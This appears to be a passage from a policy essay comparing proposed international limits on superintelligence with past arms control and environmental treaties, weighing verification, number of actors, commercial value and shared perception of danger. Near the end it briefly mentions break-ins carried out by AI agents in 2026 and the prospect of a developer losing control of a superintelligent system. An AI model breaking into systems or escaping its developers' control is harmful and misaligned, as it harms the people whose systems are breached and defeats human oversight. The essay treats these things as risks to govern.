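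The inspectors' own measurements exposed only the North Korean violation, and the punishment for it did not work. The IAEA can't punish violators, only report them to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. An AI inspectorate with the same powers could catch a country training an illegal model and be unable to stop it.

The Iraqi failure led the IAEA to write an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access at shorter notice. About 140 states have accepted it, but it is voluntary, so the countries most likely to cheat can refuse.

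### A ban without inspectors and a ban with them

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans a class of weapons but provides for no inspections. Members send one another annual reports, and the convention has a permanent staff of three. The Soviet Union joined but ran a secret program, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. According to Wasil and colleagues, Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, some of it for use on intercontinental missiles. Western governments grew suspicious in 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, but they had no right to inspect. They learned how large the program was only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

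The Biopreparat case suggests that whistleblowers are unlikely to expose a secret AI project. If Biopreparat had 50,000 employees throughout, they worked some 800,000 person-years before the first of them revealed its scale to the West. At that rate, a project with 287 people, the number OpenAI credited for GPT-4, would have about a 0.1% chance of exposure over three years. This rough estimate rests on a single case, and it surely understates the risk at an American company, whose employees can resign and call a newspaper. But it is a better guide to a closed state than the earlier assumption that each employee has a 1% chance of talking.

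In 2001 the United States rejected a proposal to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that a country could still hide banned work at sites it didn't have to declare, and that inspections could expose companies' trade secrets. Governments may well raise both objections to inspecting AI laboratories.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stronger. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visits chemical plants and has overseen the destruction of every stockpile that members declared. Any member can demand a *challenge inspection* of another at 12 hours' notice. The accused country can't refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the governing council can stop the visit. But no member had used this power by 2021, according to a source that Baker and colleagues cite. Governments may hold back because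 an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the government that demanded it and invite one in return.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The OPCW investigated and in 2021 suspended some of Syria's rights as a member, but Russia protected Syria with vetoes in the Security Council. Inspectors made it harder for Syria to deny the attacks but did not stop them.

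### Why the ozone treaty was easier

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is perhaps the most successful of these agreements. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Rich countries had to cut CFCs first, while poorer ones got ten extra years and, from 1990, money from a common fund to convert their factories. Every UN member eventually joined, and production of CFCs has almost ended.

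CFC manufacturers gave up a profitable product but could sell replacements. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted regulation for years but came out in favor of international limits in 1986, while it was developing substitutes. Trade rules gave reluctant governments another reason to join, because members stopped buying CFCs, and later products containing them, from countries that stayed out. Suppose a country exported $40 million worth of refrigerators a year to members and would pay $5 million a year more for substitutes. Staying out would save it $5 million a year but put $40 million in annual sales at risk.

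Violations of the treaty were also unusually easy to detect, because air measurements could reveal them without anyone entering a factory. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government, which had little to gain by defending the illegal producers, cracked down on them, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

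### Superintelligence on the same measures

The table rates each case on four conditions that seem to have affected the outcome. The ratings are rough judgments.

| | Visibility of the activity | Capable actors | Commercial value | Shared view of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Low inside the Soviet Union | One, with a second three years behind | Unclear at the time | Everyone had seen Hiroshima, but neither side feared a race enough |
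| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Good at declared sites, poor elsewhere | Five with bombs, others able to build them | Moderate, mainly electricity | Strong between the superpowers |
| Biological weapons | Very low | Many | High for medicine, almost none for the weapons | Strong in public, while Moscow cheated |
| Chemical weapons | Moderate | Many | High for chemicals, almost none for the weapons | Strong, with exceptions such as Syria |
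| Montreal Protocol | High, through the air itself | Few large producers | High, but replaceable | Strong after measurements of the ozone hole |
| Superintelligence | High for the largest data centers, low for research | Two countries and a handful of companies, for now | Enormous and hard to replace | Weak and disputed |

**Visibility.** Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium against standards that experts on both sides accept. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that no comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Ansari adds that chips are not radioactive, so border guards can't detect them as they might detect smuggled uranium. These problems are serious for a treaty that limits what AI can do, but less so for one that limits chips and large training runs. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification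 and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) focuses on chips for that reason. According to Hatz's summary, with enough preparation the difficulties might become no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already managed.

Inspectors would also learn more than they were supposed to. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but they didn't expect a visit to a reactor to reveal much about their army. AI is used far more widely, so a visit to a data center might expose a bank's records or a military planning system. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem in three failed rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989. Many satellites and spacecraft could serve as weapons, and checking them would have revealed other secrets. Keeping the largest training runs in separate buildings would make AI inspections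 easier to accept.

Oppenheimer's committee also put much of its hope in a technology that didn't exist yet: "denaturing", a treatment that would let uranium or plutonium fuel a power station but not a bomb. Other scientists doubted the idea almost immediately, and it never worked. An AI treaty that depended on a future device to distinguish dangerous training from harmless training would run the same risk.

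**Number of actors.** Superintelligence compares well with earlier technologies on this point, because an agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly every frontier developer. But a treaty between two countries can collapse over an unrelated dispute. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear forces until Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would stay within the warhead limits, but neither could send inspectors to check. A crisis over Taiwan could similarly disrupt an American-Chinese agreement on AI.

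**Commercial value.** The value of the forbidden activity matters more than whether private companies carry it out. Private firms also made CFCs and most of the world's industrial chemicals, and governments bound them through national law. But a chemical company that obeys the weapons ban can still sell paint and drugs, whereas an AI company would have to give up the model it hoped to sell. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI is therefore under independent pressure from commercial and military competition, so ending one would not end the other.

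People who favor a ban on superintelligence offer something like the Montreal bargain when they promise that narrower AI could still discover drugs and improve factories. Compliance would be affordable if the permitted models earned most of the money, but investors' behavior suggests they expect a great deal from the next models. Violators would also have to lose more from being shut out of trade than they hoped to gain from superintelligence, which is far more than the price of a new refrigerant.

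AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further and rejects the nuclear model altogether. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, it argues that AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium, and it adds that companies profit from spreading their models. It recommends building instead on bodies that set common standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. The argument is strong against trying to stop the spread of AI in general, but weaker against limiting the few largest training runs, which still need enormous numbers of chips. The article also concedes that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage.

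**Shared view of the danger.** Hiroshima had shown what an atomic bomb could do, but governments still failed to agree on international control of atomic weapons in 1946. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. AI has not yet caused a comparable disaster. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 alarmed many researchers but did little lasting damage, and the American president compares warnings about AI to hoaxes. The ozone treaty is a more hopeful example, because governments acted on measurements before most people had suffered any harm. But instruments could detect the ozone hole, while the danger of superintelligence is still a forecast about a machine nobody has built.

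### What a nuclear-style treaty would leave out

The Non-Proliferation Treaty worked fairly well, but it is a poor model for governing AI if the main danger is that a leading developer loses control of its own system. The treaty kept most countries from getting nuclear weapons while those that already had them built thousands more. An AI treaty on the same pattern would stop Brazil or Indonesia from training frontier models but leave the United States and China, where the leading developers are, free to race.

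The arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow are closer to what is needed, but nuclear weapons may be easier to limit than AI. Once a country can absorb an attack and still destroy its attacker, more warheads add little to its security, so it can safely accept a limit. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. Rivals might still accept a limit if they believed that exceeding it would endanger them too.

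Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it helps identify policies that won't transfer. Strengthening a treaty after somebody breaks it may be one of those policies. Robichaud argues in Asterisk that weak first rules for AI would be no reason to despair, since nuclear rules grew stronger after India's nuclear test and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program. But the Additional Protocol arrived in 1997, 29 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty it strengthened. Governments could strengthen AI rules in the same way if the first violation were an illegal training run that inspectors stopped in time, but not if it produced a superintelligence that nobody could control.
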